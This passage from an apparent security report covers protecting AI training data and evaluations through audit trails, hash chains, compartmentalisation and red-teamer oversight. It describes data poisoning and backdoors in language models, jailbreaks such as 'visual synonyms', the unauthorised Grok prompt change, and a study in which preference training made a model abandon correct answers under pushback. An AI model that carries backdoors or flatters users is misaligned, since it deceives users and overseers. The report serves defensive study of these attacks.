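Developers can close part of this gap by contract. They can require vendors to let contributors report problems directly to the developer or a regulator, and to state in every confidentiality agreement that it doesn't forbid such reports. They can also bar vendors from searching monitoring records to find out who made a report. Someone outside the contributor's chain of command would have to approve each search of those records, because a manager embarrassed by a report has a reason to call it a leak.

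## Audit trails: tracing each item to the person who made it

Since nobody can pick out one person's work by examining a finished model, a developer that discovers a hostile contributor needs an audit trail, a record, hard to alter, of who created, changed or approved each item and when. A useful trail lets the developer:

- find the person who made an item
- find everything else that person made
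- learn which models trained on those items
- prove that nobody has changed the record since

### One item's record

Suppose a tax accountant writes a sample answer about deducting a home office. The item's record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | C-4821, a pseudonym | To collect all of one person's work; a separate, restricted file links the code to her name |
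| Account | Vendor account 77310 | To spot several people using one account, or one person using several |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 to 15:10 | To place the work before or after an event, such as a password theft |
| Instructions version | 6.2 | To judge the answer by the rules she had |
| Reviewers | C-1190 approved it | To find out who else could have noticed a problem |
| Edits | C-1190 rewrote the last paragraph; the log keeps both versions | To separate her words from the reviewer's |
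| Dataset version | Finance 14 | To find the other items that went into the same mixture |
| Training run | Run 208, which produced Model B | To find the affected models |

The contributor and account fields are separate because people rent accounts. A preference label also needs the names of the models that wrote the two answers.

These records take up little storage. A million of them, at 2,000 characters each, fill about 2 gigabytes. Recording a training run in full is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne describe saving the model's parameters, the batch of data and other details at every step, but expect this to create storage bottlenecks. One copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

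### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and finding a second file with the same string should be impractical. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

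If someone changes the reviewer's name in record 500 of a vendor's 10,000-record log, that record no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate the hash, record 501 stops matching, because its hash covered record 500's old hash. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all 9,501 hashes from record 500 onwards.

A computer can do that almost instantly, so the chain alone won't stop someone who controls the whole log. The vendor also has to give the latest hash to someone else, for example by sending it to the developer every night. Anyone who later rewrites last month's records will produce hashes that don't match the developer's copies.

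The chain protects whatever people entered, including lies. If a contributor passes off a chatbot's answer as her own, or a vendor invents a contributor, the false record will pass every check. Similarly, a digital signature shows only that someone used a particular secret key, and the account holder may have handed over that key along with the account.

### Custody between vendor and developer

Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that lets people add data but never overwrite it, keeping copies in distant locations, and regularly recalculating the hashes to check for tampering. They also want developers to log every filter or modification they apply to the data. For example, a script that shortens long answers might cut the warning from the end of a medical answer. Without the log, the contributor would appear to have left out the warning. For machine-written data, they recommend recording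 which model produced each example, because such data can carry that model's hidden traits.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, makes similar recommendations. Organisations should keep a signed ledger that people can only add to, and whoever revises an item should sign the revision. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors, but it explicitly covers data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

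Audit trails are weakest for the period before the data reaches the developer. The NSA suggests that buyers consider requiring vendors to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data, but this doesn't help with tampering that the vendor hasn't found or won't admit. Banerjee and Aarne say that data from vendors such as Scale AI deserves extra scrutiny, but that vendors still need better ways to prove its integrity. They suggest research into chain-of-custody records, which list everyone who has held the data and what they did with it.

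Each contributor could receive a hash of her item as a receipt when she submits it. Suppose a vendor secretly alters 500 of 100,000 items, and the developer checks 1,000 random items against the contributors' receipts. The chance of catching at least one alteration is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99.3%. This works only if contributors keep their receipts and the developer can reach those contributors without going through the vendor. It also wouldn't expose a vendor that invents contributors, because the vendor would hold their receipts too.

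### One hostile contributor and two models

Suppose a developer establishes that contributor C-4821 was working for a rival. By then, 3,000 of her written demonstrations have gone into two models. The trail lets the developer work through the following steps:

1. Suspend her account and preserve the records.
2. Look for other accounts with the same payment details, and for items she reviewed or edited for other people.
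3. Trace the items. Suppose 1,800 of them went into Model A, and all 3,000 went into Model B. The developer also has to check any later model that trained on answers written by either one.
4. Compare her original text with the edited versions, since a reviewer may have removed some of the poison or added some.
5. Train small trial models on her items, both alone and mixed with other people's work from the same dataset version.

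The last step needs the mixture because Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned examples have no effect unless they are mixed with clean examples of the same task. They also taught one model five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language, so finding one trigger doesn't rule out others.

The second step may decide whether the clean-up works. If she also wrote 750 items on a rented account that nobody has linked to her, the developer has found only 80% of her 3,750 items. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tampered with 1% of the training data for image classifiers. Retraining from scratch without 80% of the bad images did not remove the harm, because the model learned it again from the remaining 20%. It is unclear whether removing 80% would also be too little for language models, but missing a second account could waste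 an expensive retraining run.

Deleting only the items that look suspicious can also trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which the adversary adds a set of examples that together have almost no effect. The adversary then gets the developer to remove some of them, and the rest take effect. A developer can avoid this by removing all of a hostile contributor's items, if it finds them all.

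### Retraining, clean data and unlearning

Deleting the items and retraining is the most reliable remedy, and the developer doesn't always have to start from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that restart from a saved copy of the model that the unwanted data never affected. This takes much less computation than full retraining, and it guarantees that the new model isn't trained on the deleted data. Contributors' demonstrations usually enter after a model has been trained on web text, so the developer could keep that initial training. But it needs to know when the first bad item entered training, and to have saved a copy from before then.

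Another option, which takes less computing power, is to train the poisoned model further on clean data. This is one of many machine unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods, including further training on clean data. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model used to judge film reviews.

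No method matched retraining across the different attacks. Further training on clean data did well when the poison had only made the image classifier less accurate. It raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks that targeted particular inputs, even when the model's general accuracy looked good. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the bad examples, reduced the classifier to random guessing in the accuracy test.

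Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than clean ones do, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. They may also move the parameters in directions that clean examples barely affect. Measurements in simpler models supported both explanations.

The researchers also showed how a developer could wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked. Most of the methods did well on the usual test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that the deleted examples were in the training data. But when the researchers hid faint random noise in the examples and looked for traces of it in the model, they found that the methods had left some of the poison's influence behind. *ConceptGuard* (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models, citing evidence that current methods may only obscure what a model knows.

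Goel and colleagues found a partial exception. They tested a method that weakens the parameters most affected by the known bad images. It removed a backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the bad images, but it lowered the model's overall accuracy. It also failed completely when the attack had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. That failure matters here because many contributors control only labels.

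The NSA guidance recommends adding clean data during training so that it outnumbers the poison, but this can strengthen the attack. Clarke and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 500 images with a white patch and the wrong label, "7", along with some correctly labelled digits. It then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits they had mislabelled raised that figure to 60.5%. They mixed all the data in one training run, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer trains an already poisoned model on clean data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, such training slowly weakened a backdoor.

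The developer should therefore retrain the two models trained on C-4821's data from copies saved before her first item was used, if she could have planted a backdoor. If the damage is a general, measurable loss of quality, further training on clean data is a reasonable stopgap. Retraining may not be justified if she labelled only a few comparisons and tests find no harm.

### Working backwards from a behaviour

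Developers will often notice a strange behaviour before they suspect anyone. The search for the training examples that caused it is called training data attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. One looks for training text that the model repeats exactly or almost exactly. The other estimates each example's influence using gradients, the adjustments that examples make to a model during training.

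In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoor examples in the training data for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method compares the bad answer with each training example, using the model's internal representations of both and how those representations would need to change to produce each answer. Almost all of the 100 examples it ranked highest were planted, compared with about ten for the best of six older methods. However, the search starts from a prompt that sets off the behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has discovered.

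In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a failure that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes obeyed harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They compared the model's internal activity for the two answers in each of 378,341 preference pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched the bad behaviour. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as preferred should have been rejected. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs reduced them only to 6.7%.

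Filtering by who wrote each answer gave a better result. The writers were 20 language models, four of which had supplied an unusually large share of the bad examples. Removing everything from those four reduced harmful answers to 1.2%. This may have discarded far more data, since four of 20 equal contributors would account for about 75,000 pairs. The same approach should work for people, though a group of human contributors would probably be less uniform than a model's answers.

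Sometimes only the record of sources explains a behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers when a user objected 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after, although the data contained no examples of the behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect, because the cause was spread across the whole dataset.

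In half of the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on that half, it gave in 35% of the time. With the labels reversed, it gave in 0.6% of the time. A reviewer reading individual pairs would have found nothing wrong, but a record of which model wrote each answer helps identify the cause.

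Attribution is less reliable in reinforcement learning, where the examples are the model's own attempts at tasks that people wrote. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving some early attempts extra reward. Ranking attempts only by the size of the adjustment they caused, without considering the behaviour, found the responsible ones at more than four times the rate of chance. In two of three runs, this ranking matched or beat every method designed to trace the behaviour. Those methods mostly detected when the model had learned something, rather than which attempts had taught it. Finer comparisons between individual attempts gave different results from run to run.

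A developer that traced such a ranking back to whoever wrote the task could easily accuse the wrong person. Retraining without the suspected examples is a better test. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, removing the rewarded attempts weakened the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen ones had no effect.

### What the trail can do to workers

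A complete record of someone's work contains all her mistakes. If C-4821 had been honest but made errors in 5% of her 3,000 items, an investigator would find 150 items with errors. Anyone looking for sabotage could pick a few that seem to form a pattern. The investigator should therefore compare her work with that of people who did the same tasks under the same instructions, ideally without knowing which work is hers. She should also be able to see her record and respond to it. The trail can also clear her, for example by showing that a reviewer wrote the sentence in question.

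A pseudonym gives limited protection. Suppose a vendor has 30,000 contributors, one in 200 is a dermatologist, and one in 50 of those dermatologists writes in Portuguese. That leaves three people, and the time field may be enough to tell them apart. A company trying to identify a journalist's source could use the same fields to list everyone who had seen a particular video. Under European data protection law, a pseudonymous record is still personal data for a company that can link it to a person, and the company may not keep it in a linkable form for longer than its purpose requires.

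That limit conflicts with a ledger that nobody can delete anything from. The NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material, and recommends masking personal details and erasing drives securely. A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping names outside the ledger and putting only a hash of each identity in it. The hash must also cover a long random number, or someone could identify the contributor by hashing every name on a staff list. When the developer deletes the name and the random number, the ledger still passes its checks, but the hash no longer identifies anyone.

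The developer then has to decide when to delete the records linking names to pseudonyms. If it deletes them after a year, it can't trace a backdoor that someone discovers in the second year. If it never deletes them, they will eventually expose people who stopped working for it long ago, as the Mercor breach may have done. A reasonable compromise is to keep each link while any model trained on the person's work remains in use, and to let someone outside the vendor's management decide who may look up a name. For low-risk work such as rating chatbot answers, the developer could delete names much sooner and keep only the pseudonyms. It could still remove everything one account had produced, though it could no longer identify the person behind it.

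## Compartmentalisation: limiting what any one person can see or change

Compartmentalisation means dividing information and access so that no one sees or controls more than their task needs, and it combines three principles. It limits how much harm a hostile contributor can do before anyone suspects her, while an audit trail helps the developer undo her work after discovering her.

Least privilege means giving people only the access their task requires. A tax accountant who writes sample answers needs to submit her own items but doesn't need to edit anyone else's. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, applies the principle to computer processes as well as people.

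The need-to-know principle applies the same restriction to information. The accountant needs the instructions for tax questions, but not the model's release date or the instructions for medical questions. Usage varies, and one definition collected in Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* equates need to know with least privilege.

Separation of duties means that nobody both makes and approves a change, so a dishonest person needs an accomplice. The second person will often catch honest mistakes too, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* points out.

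Need-to-know rules keep data secret, while separation of duties protects it from tampering. Least privilege can do either, depending on whether it limits what someone can read or what they can change. A system can do one well and fail at the other. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, names Bell–LaPadula as a set of access rules for secrecy and Biba as one for integrity. Bell–LaPadula stops people from reading files above their clearance or copying secrets into less protected files. But its basic rules let someone add to a secret file that she can't read, so a contributor could poison a training set without learning anything about it. Biba stops people from writing to data that has to be more trustworthy than they are. Under Biba, the accountant's answers would wait in a holding area until someone more trusted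 had checked them.

### Random tasks and contribution caps

A contributor who can choose her tasks can concentrate on the ones she wants to corrupt, for example by searching for a company's name. To prevent this, the vendor has to assign tasks at random and limit how many she can skip. If 500 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset mention the company, a contributor with unlimited skips could find about 50 of them by opening 10,000 comparisons and skipping those that don't mention it.

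Random assignment does less to limit specialists. If a project has only ten dermatologists, each will label about a tenth of the skin questions however the vendor assigns them.

A contribution cap limits how much of a dataset can come from one person. With a cap of 0.1%, nobody could label more than 100 of the 100,000 comparisons. Reversing 500 labels, roughly the number that did serious harm in Shi and colleagues' experiment, would then take five people, or one person with five rented accounts.

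A percentage cap protects less well against backdoors, because their success in Souly and colleagues' experiments depended on the number of poisoned examples. If 250 are enough, a 0.1% cap on a dataset of a million examples won't prevent a backdoor, because one contributor can still supply 1,000. A developer worried about backdoors should also cap the number of items each contributor can supply.

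Caps also make secrets harder to keep, because more people have to see the material. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons needs 200 contributors if each labels 500, but 1,000 if each is capped at 100. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the instructions, the chance of at least one leak rises from 18% to 63%. The vendor also has to screen and train five times as many people. At 20 comparisons an hour, each contributor runs out of work after five hours, which leaves them with less to lose if they get caught. Caps therefore suit ordinary chatbot ratings better than work on an unreleased model, where a small, carefully vetted group may be safer.

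### Separate teams and two-person approval

Ideally, one person writes an item, another reviews it and a third runs the filters. But a reviewer who rewrites part of an answer and then approves it has approved their own work, so someone else needs to check the new version. And if one vendor employs all three people, their employer wants the developer to accept the batch, so the developer should do at least one of the steps itself.

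Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filtering between teams. One team might look for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no insider understands the complete set of filters. They also suggest planting examples that the filters should catch, because if those get through, someone may have tampered with a filter. Under the NIST rule reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who manage access shouldn't also manage the audit records. Otherwise, an administrator could give herself access and delete the evidence.

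Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise any change to a dataset or filter. Suppose two people must approve each change and 2% of staff are hostile. If hostile staff are independent of one another, both members of a random pair will be hostile 0.04% of the time (2% × 2%). But the same government may have recruited both, or one may have helped to hire the other. If the second person is 20% likely to be hostile when the first is, the figure rises to 0.4% (2% × 20%).

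The 0.4% figure understates the risk because it covers only pairs in which both people are hostile, and an honest approver can also miss a harmful change. The table shows how often a hostile employee's change would get through.

| Share of harmful changes that honest approvers miss | Hostile staff are independent | Hostile staff are linked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% |

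If approvers miss half of the harmful changes, collusion makes little difference. They might miss far more than half of a well-disguised attack, as Draganov and colleagues' automated judge did. Two-person approval is more useful against a change that is obviously wrong on inspection, such as a dataset nobody ordered.

The approver also has to be someone the employee didn't choose. NIST's rule on two-person control, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. But an employee who knows the schedule can wait for an accomplice's turn. With a new approver every week and a 2% chance that each is an accomplice, she has a 64% chance of getting one within 50 weeks. The process is safer if the system picks the approver at random after she submits the change.

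According to the same rule, two-person control can be dangerous when someone needs to act immediately. A developer could let one person restore the last approved version of a dataset or model, but require two people to introduce a new one.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the instructions the model receives before it answers. According to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it.

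Approval is especially important for prompts because a new prompt takes effect at once, while poisoned training data first has to get through filters, training and testing. Approval offers little protection if one person can skip it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an earlier change, in February 2025, on a single employee. xAI's statement is the main evidence for what happened in May, and it did not identify who made the change.

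xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompts without review, to set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and to publish the prompts. Publishing them gives up secrecy but makes tampering easier to notice. This helps only if the published prompts are the ones Grok uses, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

### Code names and open documents at Scale AI

Scale AI gave its clients' projects code names, but contractors told Business Insider in June 2025 that they could often recognise the client from the task or the wording of the instructions. One presentation had Google's logo on it, and in some cases contractors could ask the chatbot what it was.

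A code name is weak protection when contributors read answers from the client's model, because those answers can reveal whose model it is. A contributor who wants to sell information has a strong incentive to work this out.

Business Insider also found 85 Google Docs, with thousands of pages about Scale's work for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI, that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked "confidential". People who had left a project, or had never joined it, could read its instructions even though they had no need to. Scale couldn't withdraw one person's access without closing the link to everyone.

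Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, which is arguably worse. Someone who changed a sentence in the rating instructions could have caused hundreds of honest contributors to produce the wrong labels. Business Insider did not report that anyone had done this. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it managed.

### The Mercor breach

Hiding clients' names from contributors doesn't protect the vendor's records, which may contain several developers' secrets. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a 2026 breach at Mercor put all three at risk. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in the library to steal login credentials.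 Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records.

It is unclear how much the developers lost. Reports that the hackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. Meta still paused its work with Mercor, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

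Applying least privilege to software might have reduced the damage from this attack, which screening contributors would not have prevented. If each program holds credentials for only one client's files, stealing a program's credentials exposes only that client. Mercor did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the gang's claims, so outsiders can't tell how well it had separated its clients' data.

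Monitoring can undermine compartmentalisation too. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), at least seven class actions allege that the Mercor breach exposed contractors' information, including recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims. A screenshot taken to check that a contributor is working may also show the confidential prompt she is working on. If a vendor keeps screenshots from every project in one place, someone who steals them can learn about all of its clients.

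A developer can limit its losses by dividing work among vendors, but each new vendor is another target. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, a developer with one vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything it shared. If breaches are independent, a developer that divides the work equally among four vendors has a 19% chance of losing at least a quarter, but almost no chance of losing everything. Breaches may not be independent, though, because vendors that use the same software could all lose their data at once. Mercor, for example, described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

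### Information tenting and the cost of knowing less

OpenAI has used strict compartmentalisation on its own staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, describes a system called "tenting", in which employees could see a project's code and data only if they were cleared for it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only cleared employees could discuss the o1 model in shared parts of the office during its development.

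OpenAI reportedly sped up its security changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's answers. Tenting wouldn't prevent that kind of copying, because any ChatGPT user can collect its answers, but it is better suited to protecting unreleased methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to one incident.

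Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to the specific things they needed. All-or-nothing access is a poor version of least privilege because it keeps useful information from some people and gives others far too much. The limits may also have stayed incomplete, given what five people later told Reuters about how many unrelated projects OpenAI's programmers could see.

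Contributors can also know too little to do their work well. Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about chest pain, one telling the user to call an ambulance and the other explaining how to read a heart trace. The better answer depends on whether the user is a patient or a paramedic. If the vendor hides who the intended user is to protect the developer's plans, careful raters will guess differently, and their disagreement will look like carelessness. The developer could avoid much of this by describing the intended user without naming the product.

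At least one person checking the data also needs to see the whole mixture. A team that tests only its own batch could approve poisoned examples that take effect only when mixed with clean ones, like those in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing up the filters could make them worse, and would concentrate power in the few researchers who know how they fit together. They also worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Colleagues who each know only one part of the system would struggle to recognise abuse. A developer can reduce this danger by letting a few people read the whole dataset without letting any of them change it alone. The same rule has to apply to executives, and someone they can't dismiss should keep the log of any override.

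## Red-teamers: withheld findings, leaks and independence

Restricting what people can see and change does little about a red-teamer whose most harmful act is to withhold a finding. While testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, red-teamers found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones, could get sexually explicit pictures past the defences. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. If the testers had said nothing, OpenAI would have had no bad data to filter out and no altered record to trace.

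A red-teamer who hides a flaw submits the same report as one who never found it, so the chance of detection is close to zero and even a small gain can give them a reason to stay silent. Developers choose red-teamers for their ability to attack models, so the best candidates are also the people who could do the most harm. Some outside testers also get riskier access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how organisations testing for biological and cybersecurity risks used models without the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

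A developer can log what testers do on its systems and search the logs for successful attacks that nobody reported. But OpenAI sometimes agrees not to keep a tester's data. A dishonest tester could also stop one step short of a working attack and finish it on an ordinary account after the release.

### Reasons to keep a finding

A jailbreak is a way to make a model break its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests. Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, sell it or save it for later. Testers on a flat fee earn nothing extra for reporting another flaw, so some developers also offer bounties for reported flaws.

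Bounties also give testers reasons to delay reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. A tester who had found a method for GPT-5.5 just before the increase could have doubled her reward by waiting a few days. If she had known about the increase, and OpenAI pays only the first person to report a method, waiting would have made sense unless someone else was at least 50% likely to report it first. A tester on a flat fee might also save her best discovery for the bounty. Higher rewards still help OpenAI compete with outside buyers, though a government willing to pay $500,000 can outbid it.

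A security company can attract customers by announcing a dramatic break-in, and a tester who objects to the developer's conduct may leak in protest. Some testers have a competing business. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage. Even a consultant who means no harm may leave out a flaw that would embarrass the client, in the hope of getting another contract.

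### Selection and secrecy

In 2023 OpenAI invited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety to join a Red Teaming Network that it could call on for testing as needed. The criteria in OpenAI (2023) included relevant expertise, a passion for AI safety and "no conflicts of interest". OpenAI promised to pay members for each project. Members could work as little as five hours a year and remained free to pursue other work.

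The rule about conflicts is hard to take literally. Someone who tests models for five hours a year earns her living elsewhere, and OpenAI said in a paper a year later that such outside interests were common. If OpenAI asked testers to declare their interests before each project, it could still use these people but keep a biotech founder, for example, away from unreleased features that her company could copy.

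OpenAI's biology bounty is a private programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement before trying to defeat a fixed set of biosafety challenges. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion, so a tester who finds a partial jailbreak doesn't know how much she will earn by reporting it.

Anthropic's programme is similar. Its *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. That figure is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of which company pays more now. The programme was open only to invited researchers, who got early access to an unreleased safety system. Anthropic ran it with HackerOne, which manages bounties for many firms. Anthropic also asked anyone who found a safety problem in its current systems to email the company, and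 OpenAI has separate bounties for safety and security flaws.

The contracts can stop testers from disclosing their findings for a long time. OpenAI told members of its network that their work might remain confidential indefinitely. In 2025 it published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. One requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and treats anything the assessor discovers using an unreleased model as confidential. Another ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. One extract also makes the agreement's terms confidential, which could prevent an assessor from telling readers what she wasn't allowed to say.

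### Estimating what testers left out

If two teams test the same model separately, the developer can use the overlap between their reports to estimate how many flaws exist. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Suppose team A reports 20 flaws and team B reports 15, with 5 in common. B found a quarter of A's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the model, there must be 60:

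estimated total = A's flaws × B's flaws ÷ flaws in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

The two teams have reported 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain.

Now suppose that A hides 10 flaws that B did not find. A reports only 10, and the overlap is still 5, so the estimate falls to 10 × 15 ÷ 5 = 30. The developer knows about 20 flaws and thinks there are 10 more. If the original estimate was right, there are 40 more, and A knows 10 of them. The developer can't detect this from the estimate, since testing a model with only 30 flaws could lead to the same two reports.

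To lower the estimate by hiding findings, A would need some idea of what B had missed. If A hid half of its findings at random, about half of the findings it shared with B would disappear too, and the estimate would stay at about 60 (10 × 15 ÷ 2.5). The estimate falls when A hides the flaws that other people are least likely to find, which are probably also the most valuable to a buyer. Keeping the teams apart makes it harder for A to pick out those flaws. OpenAI's network encourages members to discuss general practices and findings, which may make them better testers but could also help a dishonest member learn what the others have missed.

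The estimate can be badly wrong even when everyone is honest. Small chance differences in the overlap change it a lot, since an overlap of 3 would give an estimate of 100 and an overlap of 7 would give 43. Two teams that both find the easy flaws will overlap a lot, which makes the model look safer than it is. A team of chemists and a team of hackers will overlap very little, so the model will look less safe than it is. The developer also has to decide whether, for example, 20 prompts that all hide a harmful request in a thriller scene count as 20 flaws or one.

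Seeded flaws are weaknesses that the developer plants in a private copy of the model without telling the testers. Like gold questions, they give the developer a known answer to check results against. Suppose the developer plants 10 flaws and team A reports 3, after reporting about 6 in each of its previous tests. A may be withholding findings, or it may have done worse than usual. The developer knows what triggering each planted flaw looks like, so it can check the logs to see which ones A triggered. If A triggered 6 and reported 3, it should explain why it didn't report the others.

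Both methods are better at detecting a team that withholds many flaws than one that withholds few. If team A reports every planted flaw it finds and 19 of its 20 real ones, withholding only a universal jailbreak for biology, the overlap estimate drops from 60 to 57. Nobody would notice that change, although the missing flaw may matter more than the other 19 together. Having a second team attack the same high-risk area probably helps more than any estimate. The second team might also find the jailbreak, and the chance that it will report it reduces what a buyer would pay A.

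### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People made videos with it until OpenAI cut off access later that day. The leakers called themselves "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners".

*Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that the artists who leaked the model complained that a company worth $150 billion was asking hundreds of artists to find errors and give feedback without fair pay. The main reward was a competition to have their films shown. They also objected that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before they posted it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reports that they said they had nothing against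 AI art but felt that OpenAI was using them for publicity, which they called "art washing".

OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It said artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. It added that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritize, and that it would continue to support them with free access, grants and events.

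Threatening to dismiss the leakers would have been pointless, because they weren't being paid and no longer valued the access. OpenAI could have given them more to lose by paying them, as it had promised to pay its red-teaming network, and could have removed another grievance by letting them post their videos freely. The leak did limited damage, since it exposed neither Sora's code nor its weights. But OpenAI suspended every early tester while it investigated, so a protest by a few people interrupted the work of hundreds of others.

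### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with a security startup called Cathedral, which had broken into the company's business systems and reported the break-in through Anthropic's bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes the programme's two parts, one for technical flaws in Anthropic's systems and an invitation-only one for universal jailbreaks. Cathedral attacked the company's computers rather than its models, but a similar dispute could easily arise in a test of either.

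Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice, and warned the software makers.

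Anthropic confirms the break-in but says it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. It says Cathedral reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but not source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems.

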